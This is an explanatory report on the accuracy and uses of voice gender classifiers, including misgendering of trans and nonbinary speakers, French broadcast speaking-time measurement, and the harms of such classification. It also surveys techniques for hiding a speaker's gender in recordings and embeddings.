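Scores are high for cisgender speakers because nearly all their voices were rated at 0 or 100, so a predictor only had to separate two clusters. For trans women, pitch and vocal tract length left about half the variation in ratings unexplained. An app that sets a target pitch for a trans woman is therefore a poor guide to how others will hear her.

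Netzorg and colleagues recorded three voice teachers speaking with different combinations of pitch and resonance. With one type of speaker embedding, the average output for "male" was 0.61 when both pitch and resonance were low. It fell to 0.55 when only pitch was high and to 0.38 when only resonance was high. With the other type, pitch and resonance had about equal effects.

An MLP can have a high R² and still misgender trans women. Listeners answered "male" about as often as "female", so a classifier that matched them perfectly would probably misgender about half of these women. The proportion would differ in a group with more or less voice training.

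It could also vary with the listener. Women and men gave similar answers, but only two listeners reported another gender or none. *Voice gender diversity*, a review, found conflicting evidence on whether transgender and nonbinary listeners rate voices differently from cisgender ones.

### Why the most accurate classifier wasn't the best here

The MLP trained on all the data was the most accurate on broadcast speech, at 98.1%. The one trained only on French Common Voice was the least accurate MLP in the published comparison, at 94.2%, but it came closest to the listeners' judgements of trans women.

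Doukhan and colleagues attribute this to speaking style. Common Voice consists of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, much as the 41 speakers did, whereas the accuracy test used broadcasts. Language seems to matter less, because an MLP trained on French broadcasts and one trained on mostly English celebrity clips both had an R² of about 0.92 for trans women. The amount of data doesn't explain the result either, since the celebrity collection is about five times as long as French Common Voice.

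The two tests also measure different things. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 for a woman count equally. To predict how listeners divide over a voice, a classifier has to rank ambiguous voices correctly, and training on people whose voices are mostly unambiguous gives it few examples to learn this from.

Still, the evidence that one MLP is better than the other is weak. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, an R² of 0.94 from 21 speakers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.98, which includes the other MLP's 0.92. The researchers also picked the best of many models by their fit to these same voices, and they don't describe using separate voices to fit the calibration curve. Both problems probably make the figures somewhat too high, but the advantage over pitch, 0.94 against 0.49, is far too large for them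 to explain.

### Trans men and nonbinary speakers

*Voice Passing* included no trans men, and no published test appears to report how often an ordinary two-output classifier mislabels them. Wong collected recordings of 66 transmasculine people, which provide indirect evidence. Measured with one pitch tracker, their pitch averaged 119 Hz and ranged from 78 to 185 Hz. That average is close to the 123 Hz of the men in the smoking study, so a classifier that relies on pitch would label most of them "male".

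But the estimate depends on the pitch tracker. Praat gave an average of 151 Hz and a maximum of 489 Hz for the same collection, though the maximum is almost certainly a measurement error. A classifier with a cut-off of 156 Hz would mislabel many more of these speakers if it used Praat's pitch values. Some participants were not taking testosterone.

Pitch is a weak indicator of how transmasculine people perceive their own voices. Most described their voices as between male and female, and those who called their voices "somewhat male" had a lower average pitch than those who called them "very male".

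A classifier that can only output male or female is always wrong about a nonbinary speaker's gender identity. Ellis and colleagues cite surveys in which up to 5% of people in Generation Z identify as nonbinary. If 5% of the speakers in a sample were nonbinary, a classifier that was right about everyone else would be 95% accurate. No published test appears to report how often classifiers match the perceived gender of nonbinary speakers.

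Casual Conversations would allow a small test, since Sheppard and colleagues report that it has separate categories for transgender men, transgender women and nonbinary people.

### Accent and ethnicity

Many studies have found that speech recognition makes more errors for some accents and dialects, including African American English, but there is little evidence on whether gender classification does too. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models on synthetic English speech in six accents. The models identified the speaker's gender with 50.0%, 78.3% and 98.3% accuracy, but the paper does not break these results down by accent. The figures are consistent with 60 clips per model, or about ten per accent.

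Comparisons between languages, such as the MERaLiON Team's, are only a rough substitute for a test of accent, because the datasets also differ in recording quality and emotion. A fair test would record speakers with different accents reading the same text on the same equipment, and measure accuracy separately for women and men in each accent group.

No published study appears to measure a voice gender classifier's error rate by ethnicity, so there are no grounds for saying whether these classifiers work equally well across ethnic groups. Such a study would need to separate ethnicity from accent, since people of the same ethnicity can have very different accents.

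### A model that got no male voice right

Instead of training a classifier, developers increasingly use general-purpose models that accept sound. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, April 2026) tested four models that process text, images, sound and video. Each model had to identify the speaker's gender in 120 clips of women and 120 of men from each of two collections. The table gives the share of correct answers, counting missing or invalid answers as errors.

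| Model | Casual Conversations, women | Casual Conversations, men | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99.2% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 95.8% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3n | 75.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.0% | 1.7% | 58.3% | 0% |

Phi-4 Multimodal classified none of the men in Common Voice correctly. It labelled about two thirds of them "female" and gave no valid answer for the rest. On Casual Conversations it answered "female" for 92% of all clips. Its 95% accuracy for women therefore doesn't mean that it can identify women's voices, because a program that always answered "female" would score 100% on women.

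The smaller gaps are less certain. On Common Voice, Gemini was 10 points more accurate for men, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Qwen was 6.6 points more accurate for women, but the margin was about 8 points, so there may be no gap. Elobaid thinks the longer clips in Casual Conversations made that collection easier for most of the models.

All four models date from 2025, and three of them are small, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. They still show that a developer should test a general-purpose model on both women and men before relying on it. Casual Conversations would also have allowed a test on transgender speakers, but Elobaid reports results only for "female" and "male".

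Models that take speech as input and reply in speech can also infer a speaker's gender from the words instead of the voice. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested such models in three languages, using synthetic voices whose intended gender was known. When what speakers said didn't fit the stereotype of their gender, one model relied on the words and misgendered most of these speakers in all three languages. A classifier that receives only pitch statistics can't make this mistake.

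### Balanced data and adjusted thresholds

The most obvious remedy for a gap between men and women is to train on equal numbers of each. Doukhan and colleagues discarded male speakers at random until the numbers matched, dropping 2,312 of 3,070 from French Common Voice. They also used a measure that penalised differences in loss between men and women to decide when to stop training. The resulting MLPs still had gaps of 0.1 to 5.8 points, depending on the training collection.

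An earlier classifier trained on one of the same collections had a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 1.3 for the new MLP. Balancing by sex may have helped narrow the gap, but the new model also used speaker embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. Balancing by sex also doesn't correct for differences in age within each sex.

Adding trans women's voices to the training data with the label "female" might reduce misgendering, though nobody appears to have measured the effect. But if a trans woman's voice is acoustically the same as some man's, a classifier that uses only the voice must give both speakers the same label, and so misgender at least one of them.

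Moving the threshold takes less work, but it reduces errors for one group while increasing them for another. In the 2022 study with WavLM features, a classifier with an adjustable threshold was slightly less accurate overall.

A single threshold can't correct an accuracy gap between men and women that reverses with age. For the most accurate MLP in *Voice Passing*, lowering the threshold for classifying a voice as female would reduce errors on women over 65 but increase errors on young men, who already had lower accuracy than young women. Separate thresholds for each age group would avoid this, but the program would need to know or estimate the speaker's age, and a wrong estimate would add errors.

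### A third output, a score or no answer

Some developers have added a third category. Doukhan and colleagues cite a system with the outputs "male", "female" and "transgender" that was 83% accurate on cisgender and transgender speakers. They also cite an app that sorts voices into "masculine", "feminine" and "androgynous", although its MLP was trained on two genders. Its labels matched speakers' judgements of their own voices 88% of the time.

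Unlike "androgynous", which describes a voice, "transgender" describes a person's history, which many trans people's voices don't reveal. Even a fairly accurate program would usually be wrong when it labelled someone in a general population transgender. If 10 of 1,000 callers are transgender and the program flags 83% of them, it finds about 8. If it also flags 5% of the other 990, that adds about 50 people, so only about one in seven flagged callers is transgender.

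A continuous score avoids forcing ambiguous voices into a category, and it has the best measured result of these remedies, the R² of 0.94 for trans women. So it suits voice training, where small changes matter. But a program that must choose between "Mr" and "Ms" still needs a threshold, which brings back the same errors. The evidence covers only French read speech.

A score of 50% can mean that half of the listeners hear a woman and half a man, or that all of them hear something in between. The listeners in *Voice Passing* mostly had to choose a gender, so their answers can't distinguish these cases as well as slider ratings could.

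The program can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. In the invented calibration test, the classifier made 62 errors on 1,000 recordings, 27 of them at confidences above 0.9. If it answered only above 0.9, it would leave 100 recordings unlabelled and its error rate on the other 900 would be 3.0%, compared with 6.2% on all 1,000.

Letting a classifier decline to answer seems sensible for voices near the boundary between male and female, where a forced answer carries little information. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) tested two classifiers on synthetic voices altered to sound neutral. One labelled as female 59% of the originally female voices and 51% of the originally male ones.

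*Voice or Stereotype?* recommends testing refusals and expressions of uncertainty in speech models, but no published study appears to measure how letting a classifier give no answer affects error rates for different groups of speakers. Such a study should also report how often each group gets no answer, since this might happen much more often to trans women than to cisgender women.

A missing answer doesn't necessarily reflect caution. Phi-4 Multimodal gave no valid answer for 40% of the women and 32.5% of the men in Common Voice, and it misclassified every man for whom it gave one. Abstaining when confidence is low also wouldn't help a trans woman whose voice almost every listener hears as male, because a classifier that matches the listeners will label her male with high confidence.

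## Uses of voice gender classification and the harms it can do

The harm a wrong label does depends on how people use the label. Some people use voice gender classifiers only to add up the labels of many speakers, so a wrong label may shift a statistic slightly, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Others act on one person's label. A wrong label can then make a machine call a woman "sir", and an opposite error about somebody else doesn't undo that.

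### Counting women's speaking time in France

The best-documented use for counting is in France, where the National Audiovisual Institute (INA) archives television and radio. In *Describing Gender Equality in French Audiovisual Streams with a Deep Learning Approach*, Doukhan, Poels and colleagues (2018) analysed about 700,000 hours of programmes from 2001 to 2018, covering 22 television channels and 21 radio stations.

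Women's share of speaking time rose from about 25% in 2004 to about 33% in 2018. On private channels, women's share was lower at the hours with the largest audiences. According to INA, it was 7.73% on the sports channel Eurosport. Women had more than half of the speaking time on only one of the 43 channels, Chérie FM, a radio station that broadcasts more than 80% music.

INA's software detects speech, then labels each stretch "female" or "male" with a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the spectrum. *An Open-Source Speaker Gender Detection Framework for Monitoring Gender Equality* reports that INA trained the network on 2,284 French speakers, and that the software's error in the share of speaking time was below 0.6% per hour of broadcast. But the test recordings were mostly news and debates, which are easier to classify than cartoons, films or advertisements.

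Doukhan, Maertens and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *InaGVAD*, from 277 one-minute excerpts chosen at random from all hours of the day on 28 channels. Two annotators labelled the speech by ear, without seeing the picture, and could answer "I don't know". The table shows how INA's software did on the 217 minutes set aside for testing.

| Broadcasts | Segment error | Error in women's share (points) | Typical error per one-minute excerpt (points) |
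|---|---|---|---|
| General radio | 5.9% | 0.7 too low | 4.4 |
| News television | 6.5% | 1.0 too low | 4.3 |
| Music radio | 16.3% | 3.6 too low | 15.8 |
| General television | 25.5% | 1.4 too high | 16.6 |
| All | 14.6% | 0.1 too high | 13.3 |

The segment error is the total time in which the software mistook noise or music for a voice, missed speech, or chose the wrong gender, divided by the total duration of speech. Most of the 14.6% error comes from the first two kinds of mistake. The software chose the wrong gender for 4.8% of women's speech and 1.6% of men's.

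The software's overall estimate of women's share was off by only 0.1 points, partly because it overestimated the share on general television, which supplied the most speech, and underestimated it everywhere else. A sample with more music radio would have given a larger error. Chérie FM's lead is also uncertain, because the software's estimates are least accurate for music radio.

### Why errors cancel in a total

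Errors also cancel within a single channel. Let p be women's true share of speaking time, e_f the proportion of women's speech that the software labels "male", and e_m the proportion of men's speech that it labels "female". Then

measured share = p(1 − e_f) + (1 − p)e_m

The first term is the women's speech that the software labels correctly, and the second is the men's speech that it counts as women's. The 2016 network trained on the Becker dataset mislabelled 4.5% of women's recordings and 2.0% of men's. With those error rates, a true share of 30% women's speech is measured as 30.0%, because about as much men's speech is counted as women's as the reverse. A true share of 50% is measured as 48.7%.

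The errors cancel exactly when p × e_f equals (1 − p) × e_m, which means

p = e_m / (e_f + e_m)

or 30.1% for this network. Lower shares come out too high and higher ones too low. Differences shrink as well, because a true difference between two channels or two years is multiplied by 1 − e_f − e_m, here 0.935. A rise from 25% to 33.3% would look like 7.8 points instead of 8.3. So a classifier with these error rates understates both inequality between channels and progress over time, but only slightly.

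Given how often INA's software confused women and men in the 2024 test, it would measure a true share of 35% as 34.4%. The measured error was smaller and in the other direction, so other mistakes, such as taking noise for a voice, must have offset the confusions, partly by luck.

The formula also assumes that error rates are the same everywhere. Classifiers tend to mislabel older women more often, so a channel with many older women would get too low a share.

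### What the counts are used for

INA now publishes the results on a public website. According to FIAT/IFTA (2026), the international federation of television archives, the site presents analysis of nearly two million hours from twenty channels, covering speaking time, topics and people in the news. For 2025, INA (2026) reports women's shares of 44% on TF1, the channel with the largest audience, 31% on the news channel CNews and 20% on the talk station RMC. INA warns that its tools are imperfect and that the numbers only indicate trends.

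The 24-point gap between TF1 and RMC is far larger than any plausible error. Most channels' figures changed by two points or less from the year before. These changes can be real, since a constant error has little effect on them, but a change in the amount of music or fiction could also produce them.

France's broadcasting regulator, Arcom, uses the same software. For Arcom's *La représentation des femmes dans les programmes audiovisuels qui concourent à l'information* (2026), a contractor watched more than 700 news programmes, magazine shows and documentaries and classified nearly 17,000 people by hand. Women were 39% of the people on air but had 37% of the speaking time.

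The software's errors may account for much of that two-point difference, since at the confusion rates in the 2024 test, a true share of 39% would be measured as 38.1%. The gap in news magazines and documentaries is more convincing, because women's share of speaking time there was eight points below their share of people. In news bulletins it was five points above, which Arcom attributes to female reporters who speak off camera.

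Counting by hand showed that the imbalance came from guests and experts. Women were 51% of presenters but 34% of studio guests and 28% of experts. Arcom recommends that channels find more female guests and experts, for example by funding directories, and plans new rules with parity targets. It is harder to tell whether the measurements themselves have changed anything. Women's share of people on air rose from 34% in 2013 to 39% in 2023 and has been flat since.

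### When a program acts on one person's label

Suppose the 2016 network labels 10,000 callers, 3,000 of whom are women. At its measured error rates, it mislabels about 136 women and 137 men. These errors nearly cancel, so the count of women is almost right. But if a phone system uses the labels to choose between "sir" and "madam", 273 people hear the wrong one. Many will hear it again the next time they call, because errors often come from lasting traits of the voice.

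Companies and researchers have proposed many uses of this kind, but few have clear evidence of deployment:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Voice-training apps | In use, often with simple pitch ranges |
| Call handling | Tested on recorded calls, little public evidence of use |
| Music recommendations based on the voice | Patented by Spotify, which said in 2021 that it had never used the technology |
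| Choosing grammatical gender in speech translation | Shown in research models |
| Different answers for men and women from speech language models | Tested in research models, with small differences |

Voice training is an unusual use because the users want to know what gender their voices suggest. Popular apps such as Voice Tools and Voice Pitch Analyzer show the user's pitch against a pink range for female voices and a blue one for male voices. In *Beyond the "Industry Standard"*, Povinelli, Zhu and Zhao (2025) interviewed six voice experts and ten transgender voice trainees about such tools. Eight of the ten trainees found pitch displays useful for exercises or tracking progress.

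Seven trainees and four experts also thought that linking pitch directly to gender gives pitch too much weight. One trainee learned this when she used a voice changer that only shifted pitch, and other players in online games still disagreed about her gender. This fits the listening test in *Voice Passing*, where pitch explained only about half of the variation in how people heard trans women's voices.

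A better classifier wouldn't solve every problem. One nonbinary trainee wanted people to hear them as male most of the time but occasionally as female, and another had given up a voice goal and accepted the voice they had. Apps with a fixed female or male target don't suit either of them. Some trainees had strained their voices by trying to reach their goal too quickly. The experts preferred small steps, which an app could offer without classifying anyone's gender.

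Call handling is a more obvious commercial use. A company could use the gender label to choose a form of address, send callers to different staff or check the voice against the gender on the customer's account. Levitan and colleagues showed that classifiers work fairly well on calls to an automated telephone service, but they tested recordings and did not study callers' reactions. There appears to be no public account of a company treating callers differently because of such a label, but companies have little reason to publicise the practice, so this is weak evidence that none do it.

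### Spotify's patent

In February 2018 Spotify applied for a patent on a system that listens to a user's voice and background noise, and received the patent in January 2021 (Hulaud, 2021, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal*). According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify's latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state*, the system would detect "emotional state, gender, age, or accent" and use them to recommend content.

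Access Now, a digital rights organisation, asked Spotify in April 2021 to abandon the technology. Its objections, set out in *Dear Spotify* (2021), include constant listening, emotional manipulation, the risk of data theft and discrimination against trans and nonbinary people. Spotify replied within two weeks that it had never used the technology in a product and had no plans to. More than 180 musicians and human rights groups then asked for a public promise never to use, license or sell it. Access Now reports that Spotify did not answer by the 18 May deadline.

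The patent concerns recommendations, although critics often discuss it as a case of targeted advertising. The link to advertising comes from an earlier Spotify patent on detecting personality traits, which mentions personalised content. Music Business Worldwide presumed that this included audio advertisements. The case shows that a large company considered inferring gender from the voice worth patenting, but not that anyone has received an advertisement or a song because of it.

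### Translation and the gender of "I"

In Italian, the "become" in "I have become a student" is "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. A speech translation program can default to one form or choose based on the speaker's voice, so it may classify the speaker by gender even if nobody designed it to.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, examined how two kinds of translation model choose. They used English talks with known speakers and between 309 and 453 gendered words per target language. The models had learned from the same data but differed greatly in accuracy:

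| Model | Feminine words correct | Masculine words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77–81% | 91–94% |
| Conformer | 39–50% | 73–77% |

The ranges cover Spanish, French and Italian. Random guessing would give 50%, so the Conformer was no better than chance for feminine words and often worse. Both models favoured masculine forms.

To see where this came from, the researchers replaced the sound input with zeros, which left the Transformer with only what it had learned about the target language. It then gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, although they made up only 68% to 71% of the relevant words in the training data. Restoring the sound often reversed this tendency. Between 70% and 78% of the feminine forms the Transformer then produced were ones it had given the lower probability without the sound.

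The researchers then hid small parts of the spectrum over time and checked whether the gender of the translated word changed. Hiding at most a fifth of the most influential parts reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases. In those cases, the range of the first two formants had more influence than the pitch range. The most influential word for the Transformer was most often "I", which has no gender in English but still carries information about the speaker's voice when spoken. Shifting a speaker's pitch alone would therefore probably not stop such a model from inferring gender.

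Conti and colleagues tested research models, chosen because their training data are public, so their results may not hold for the live speech translation products already widely available through earphones. The researchers don't recommend using the voice to choose gender, even though it improved accuracy. A model that ignores the voice will misgender many women by defaulting to the masculine. Using the voice will reduce the number of women misgendered overall, but the model will tend to misgender a trans woman whom listeners hear as a man. Letting users state their gender once in the settings would avoid both errors, as would wording the translation neutrally where the language allows it.

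### Do speech models answer men and women differently?

General-purpose models that take speech as input could treat men and women differently without producing a gender label. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* tests six versions of LLaMA-Omni, a research model. The models received the same 1,151 questions in four male and four female synthetic voices and chose between written answers.

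The paper measures the overlap between the answers given to four male and four female voices, where 1 means no difference. On questions unrelated to gender, such as which restaurant to choose, the overlap was between 0.91 and 0.95. If one of the eight voices gets a different answer from the rest, the overlap for that question is 3/5, or 0.6. If this happened on one question in eight and all the other answers were identical, the average would be 0.95. With only four voices per gender, some of the differences may also come from individual voices.

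The models had a different problem on 449 questions with stereotyped answers. Five of the six leaned towards answers associated with men, mostly regardless of who asked. The paper states that all six did, but its results show no significant preference in the sixth. A woman using one of those five would therefore tend to get answers that fit a stereotype of men.

Another 300 questions had answers that depend on sex, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?" The models again gave men's and women's voices largely the same answers, with an overlap of 0.83 to 0.94. The paper counts this as a failure to use relevant information. But a voice doesn't reveal anyone's chromosomes, and a wrong guess could matter for a medical question. When the models had a neutral option, they tended to choose it, which seems better.

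So the experiment is weak evidence that speech models generally answer men and women differently. It also provides little evidence about the products of late 2026, which are much more capable than the models tested and may be better at detecting gender from a voice.

### Harm from wrong and right classifications

Misgendering is the most direct harm from a wrong classification, and its seriousness depends on the setting. If a translation uses a masculine verb form for a woman, she has to notice and correct it, which she can do only if she knows the language well enough. A phone system that calls a trans woman "sir" in front of colleagues may reveal to them that she is transgender.

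A wrong label can also block access to a service. A bank might ask extra security questions when the classifier's output doesn't match the gender on the account. If the bank had 10,000 cisgender customers, half of them women, and 50 trans women whose accounts say "female", a classifier with the error rates of the 2016 network would cause it to stop about 325 cisgender customers. If the classifier mislabeled half of the trans women, about as often as the listeners in *Voice Passing* did, the bank would also stop 25 of them. Most of the people stopped would be cisgender, so someone at the bank who looked only at the total might not notice that a trans woman was about fifteen times as likely to be stopped as a cisgender customer.

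A correct classification can do harm too. An employer could use one to reject women who apply by phone, or a harasser could use one to find women in a voice chat. Better accuracy reduces harm from mislabeling but makes this kind of discrimination easier. Laws forbid some of these uses, but people can't invoke those laws if they never learn that a program classified them.

Whether a classification is right also depends on whether the label refers to gender identity or sex assigned at birth. If a program labels a trans woman "male", the label doesn't match her gender identity but may match her sex assigned at birth. For her, that can be worse than a random error, because the label can reveal that she is transgender. Sanchez and colleagues warn that a system good at detecting sex assigned at birth could in the worst case be used for "outing" trans people and discriminating against them.

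This danger is greatest when the program can compare its output with something else, such as a name or an identity document. A mismatch is still poor evidence that a person is transgender. In the bank example, only 25 of the 350 people stopped were transgender. But someone who wants to discriminate may not care about the other 325, who could also suffer from the suspicion.

### What is known about the people affected

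Most of these harms are plausible but undocumented. Sanchez and colleagues argue that classifiers trained without trans and nonbinary speakers will cause "persistent and predictable harm", and cite an account in the book *Design Justice* of travelling as a transgender person. That account concerns airport body scanners, which classify bodies rather than voices. It makes the concern more credible, but it can't show how often voice classifiers cause similar problems.

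In interviews by Povinelli and colleagues, one man said he wanted a voice so masculine that coworkers who misgendered him would look silly. Two trainees wanted people to hear them as cisgender so that they would be safe in dangerous situations. Experts said that distress about their voice can motivate people to train, but can also stop them from practising, because every exercise means hearing it. Software that misgenders such people could plausibly harm them, not just annoy them.

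But these are ten people, recruited through a university and online communities, who had been training their voices for at least three months. They chose their software and could stop using it, whereas a caller may not know that a classifier is running. No published study appears to have followed people whom a voice gender classifier misgendered, locked out of a service or outed, so nobody can say how common these harms are.

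### Should anyone build these systems?

Sanchez and colleagues hold that a program can only guess gender from a voice, and they question whether such systems are useful at all. Access Now goes further and argues that inferring gender always discriminates against trans and nonbinary people.

Doukhan, Maertens and colleagues, who measure speaking time, acknowledge that reliable labels for gender identity require a statement from the speaker. Their annotators recorded only what they heard. A count based on such labels measures the share of speaking time given to voices that sound female. This is reasonable if the concern is what audiences hear, but less suitable for finding out how many women a channel employs.

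Critics can reply that these distinctions disappear when the figures reach the public, since a headline about "women's speaking time" doesn't mention perceived gender. The software also adds nonbinary people's speech to the men's or the women's total. In the 2024 test, the annotators answered "I don't know" for 2.6% of speech on general television and for none elsewhere, and the researchers split that time equally between women and men. The split barely changes the totals, but it means nobody can use them to learn whether nonbinary people are on air.

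The strongest argument for using voice classification to measure men's and women's speaking time is that the inequality is large and would be hard to demonstrate otherwise. If men speak twice as long as women, misclassifying a few speakers doesn't change the conclusion. Without the two categories, it would be impossible to show a disparity such as women getting a third of the speaking time.

People could do the counting instead of software. The annotators in the 2024 test spent about 20 minutes on each minute of sound, though they also labelled noises, music and age. At that rate, labelling a random sample of 1,000 minutes would take about 333 hours and give women's share to within about three percentage points. That is feasible for one national figure, but separate figures for 43 channels in each of 18 years would take up to 774 such samples, or about 258,000 hours. People can therefore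 show that men speak more overall, but showing how the difference varies by channel and year nearly requires software.

When a use affects one person, an app, translation program or phone system can usually ask for the person's gender or do without it, which is much simpler than classifying their voice. Asking takes a few seconds and is more accurate than any classifier for people whose voices don't match their gender. Voice training is an exception, because users already know their gender and want to know how others will hear them. The case for classifying voices is therefore good for archives, where nobody can ask the speakers and only totals matter, but poor for most services that deal with a person directly.

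It is difficult in practice to keep measurement separate from labelling individuals. INA released its software as open source so that others could check and repeat its measurements, but the same program can label a single caller. Withholding it would achieve little, since a simple cut-off on mean pitch classifies most callers correctly, and that cruder method would be worse for the people whom a wrong label would harm most.

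## Hiding a speaker's gender in recorded speech

People who want to keep their gender private can't stop others from running a gender classifier on their voice, so they have to change the recording before they send it. Dictating a message requires sharing only the words, and logging into a bank by voice requires sharing only the speaker's identity, but the recording also reveals their gender. Chouchane, Kerenciler and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics*, point to lending as a concern because studies have found that banks treat women and men differently.

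Knowing a speaker's gender also makes it easier to identify them. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) described 72 celebrities by gender, age group, accent and profession, and 28 of them had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. A much smaller share would be unique in a large population, but each known attribute still shortens the list of candidates.

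### What the attacker knows

An attacker is anyone who receives or intercepts the recording and tries to infer the speaker's gender from it. A fixed attacker uses a classifier trained on ordinary speech. A retrained attacker has a copy of the protection software, runs labelled recordings through it and trains a classifier on the altered speech. The retrained attacker is realistic because a company can hardly keep software secret if many people use it.

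Researchers usually measure how well a method hides gender by the equal error rate (EER). They adjust the classifier's threshold until it mislabels the same percentage of women as of men, and that percentage is the EER. Accuracy at this threshold is 100% minus the EER, whatever the proportion of women. Protection is best at an EER of 50%, where the classifier does no better than chance. An EER of 90% would give almost no protection, because an attacker could reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time.

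A defence can reduce an attacker's classifier to guessing and still leave gender easy to infer if the attacker retrains it. Suppose the classifier uses only average pitch, and the defence gives every speaker the same average pitch. The classifier can then only guess, but the formants haven't changed, so the attacker can retrain it to use those instead.

### Shifting pitch and formants

The simplest defence moves everyone's pitch to a value between the typical male and female ones. If a speaker's pitch has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the targets are μ_t and σ_t, each pitch value f becomes

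f_new = μ_t + (σ_t / σ)(f − μ)

This conversion preserves the melody of a sentence. For example, a man's pitch might average 110 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz. If the target mean is 150 Hz and the target standard deviation is 25 Hz, a stressed word that he raises to 130 Hz would rise to 175 Hz instead.

Changing only the pitch of a recording does very little to hide the speaker's gender. Noé, Miao and colleagues (2022) tested this defence in *Hiding speaker's sex in speech using zero-evidence speaker representation*. It lowered the fixed attacker's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.7%, and retraining the attacker brought accuracy back up to 95.6%. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, rose from 4.0% to 4.4%.

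Human listeners aren't easily misled by pitch either. Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis (2024), in *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices*, raised two synthetic male voices to about 166 Hz and played them to 35 people. For one of the voices, the listeners' gender judgements did not differ significantly from their judgements of ordinary male voices. Adding a woman's intonation and timing made both voices more ambiguous. Two voices are too few to show how much speaking style matters in general, but a defence that ignores it probably leaves a usable clue to the speaker's gender.

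The McAdams method moves formants without changing pitch. It expresses each formant's frequency as an angle φ between 0 and π, where π corresponds to half the sampling rate, and replaces φ with φ^α. The software draws α at random between 0.5 and 0.9 for each recording. At 16,000 samples a second, formants below about 2,500 Hz move up and those above it move down. A man's first formant at 500 Hz moves to between 588 and 1,128 Hz, and a woman's at 603 Hz moves to between 696 and 1,239 Hz, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

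Rahman and colleagues tested this method with an MLP that takes speaker embeddings as input and was trained only on unprotected speech. The MLP's accuracy for gender fell from 99% to 80%. The method was designed to hide identity and leaves pitch unchanged, so it is not surprising that accuracy stayed this high.

### Removing gender from a speaker embedding

A bank can verify customers by voice without receiving the recording. The customer's phone can compute a speaker embedding, remove the gender information and send only the result.

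Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, did this with three small networks. An encoder compresses the embedding x, a decoder reconstructs it as x̂, and a classifier predicts gender from the compressed version. Let q be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct gender. Training alternates between two losses:

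- Classifier: −log q
- Encoder and decoder: (1 − cos(x, x̂)) − log(1 − q)

The first part of the second loss is small when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original, which preserves the speaker's identity. The second part is small when the classifier is wrong. The decoder also receives a gender score as a separate input, so the encoder's output doesn't have to include gender. To hide a speaker's gender, the software sets that score to 0.5.

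The second part of the loss is flawed because it is 0.69 when the classifier is guessing (q = 0.5) but only 0.11 when the classifier is confidently wrong (q = 0.1). The encoder can therefore lower its loss by making women look like men and men like women, but an attacker who notices the swap can reverse it. The alternating updates to the classifier counteract this but don't guarantee that the gender information is gone.

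The method appeared to hide gender almost perfectly from a fixed classifier, whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Speaker verification became modestly less accurate, with its EER rising from 1.7% to 2.4%.

Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A bridge between features and evidence for binary attribute-driven perfect privacy* that this kind of test "can be misleading", and they retrained the attacker. They measured how much information about gender the classifier's scores disclose, in bits. Protection had cut this from 0.619 to 0.009 (99%) in the original test, but only from 0.703 to 0.179 (75%) with a retrained MLP.

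Their replacement uses an invertible network that rearranges the embedding so that one coordinate holds all the evidence about gender, in the form

log [P(x | male) / P(x | female)]

Setting this coordinate to zero makes the embedding equally likely for a man and a woman, and running the network backwards then gives a protected embedding. The retrained attacker recovered 0.029 bits from the protected embeddings, 96% less than before, and speaker verification had an equal error rate of 2.1%. The attacker was trained on only 71 people and overfitted to them, so one trained on more data might recover more.

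Gender is harder to remove from newer embeddings. Chouchane and colleagues applied the adversarial method to embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN, a more accurate network than the one behind x-vectors, and even a fixed gender classifier had an AUC of 0.98. Adding random noise to the compressed embedding during training lowered the AUC to 0.55 but raised the EER for verifying speakers from 1.1% to 8.1%. Adding noise during use as well lowered the AUC to 0.50 but raised the verification EER by about 20 more percentage points, which would make the embedding nearly useless to a bank for verifying customers.

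The noise satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no output is more than e^ε times as likely for one voice as for another. A small ε gives strong protection. The strongest setting reported in detail has ε = 15, which allows a ratio of about 3.3 million, so the guarantee provides almost no protection. Only experiments can show how much the noise protects speakers in practice, and Chouchane and colleagues did not retrain their attacker on protected embeddings.

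### Resynthesis in a neutral voice

To protect a recording instead of an embedding, software can split the speech into components and regenerate it in another voice. The 2022 system by Noé and colleagues extracts the pitch curve, a speaker embedding, and features that describe what the person said. It shifts the pitch to the neutral target, sets the embedding's gender coordinate to zero, and passes all three to a vocoder, a network that generates sound from them.

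The table gives the attacker's accuracy, calculated as 100% minus the EER.

| Recordings | Fixed attacker | Retrained attacker | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | – | 4.0% |
| Resynthesised without protection | 95.7% | 96.0% | 4.8% |
| Same average embedding for everyone | 75.1% | 79.4% | 4.9% |
| Gender-neutral embedding | 71.0% | 75.9% | 4.8% |

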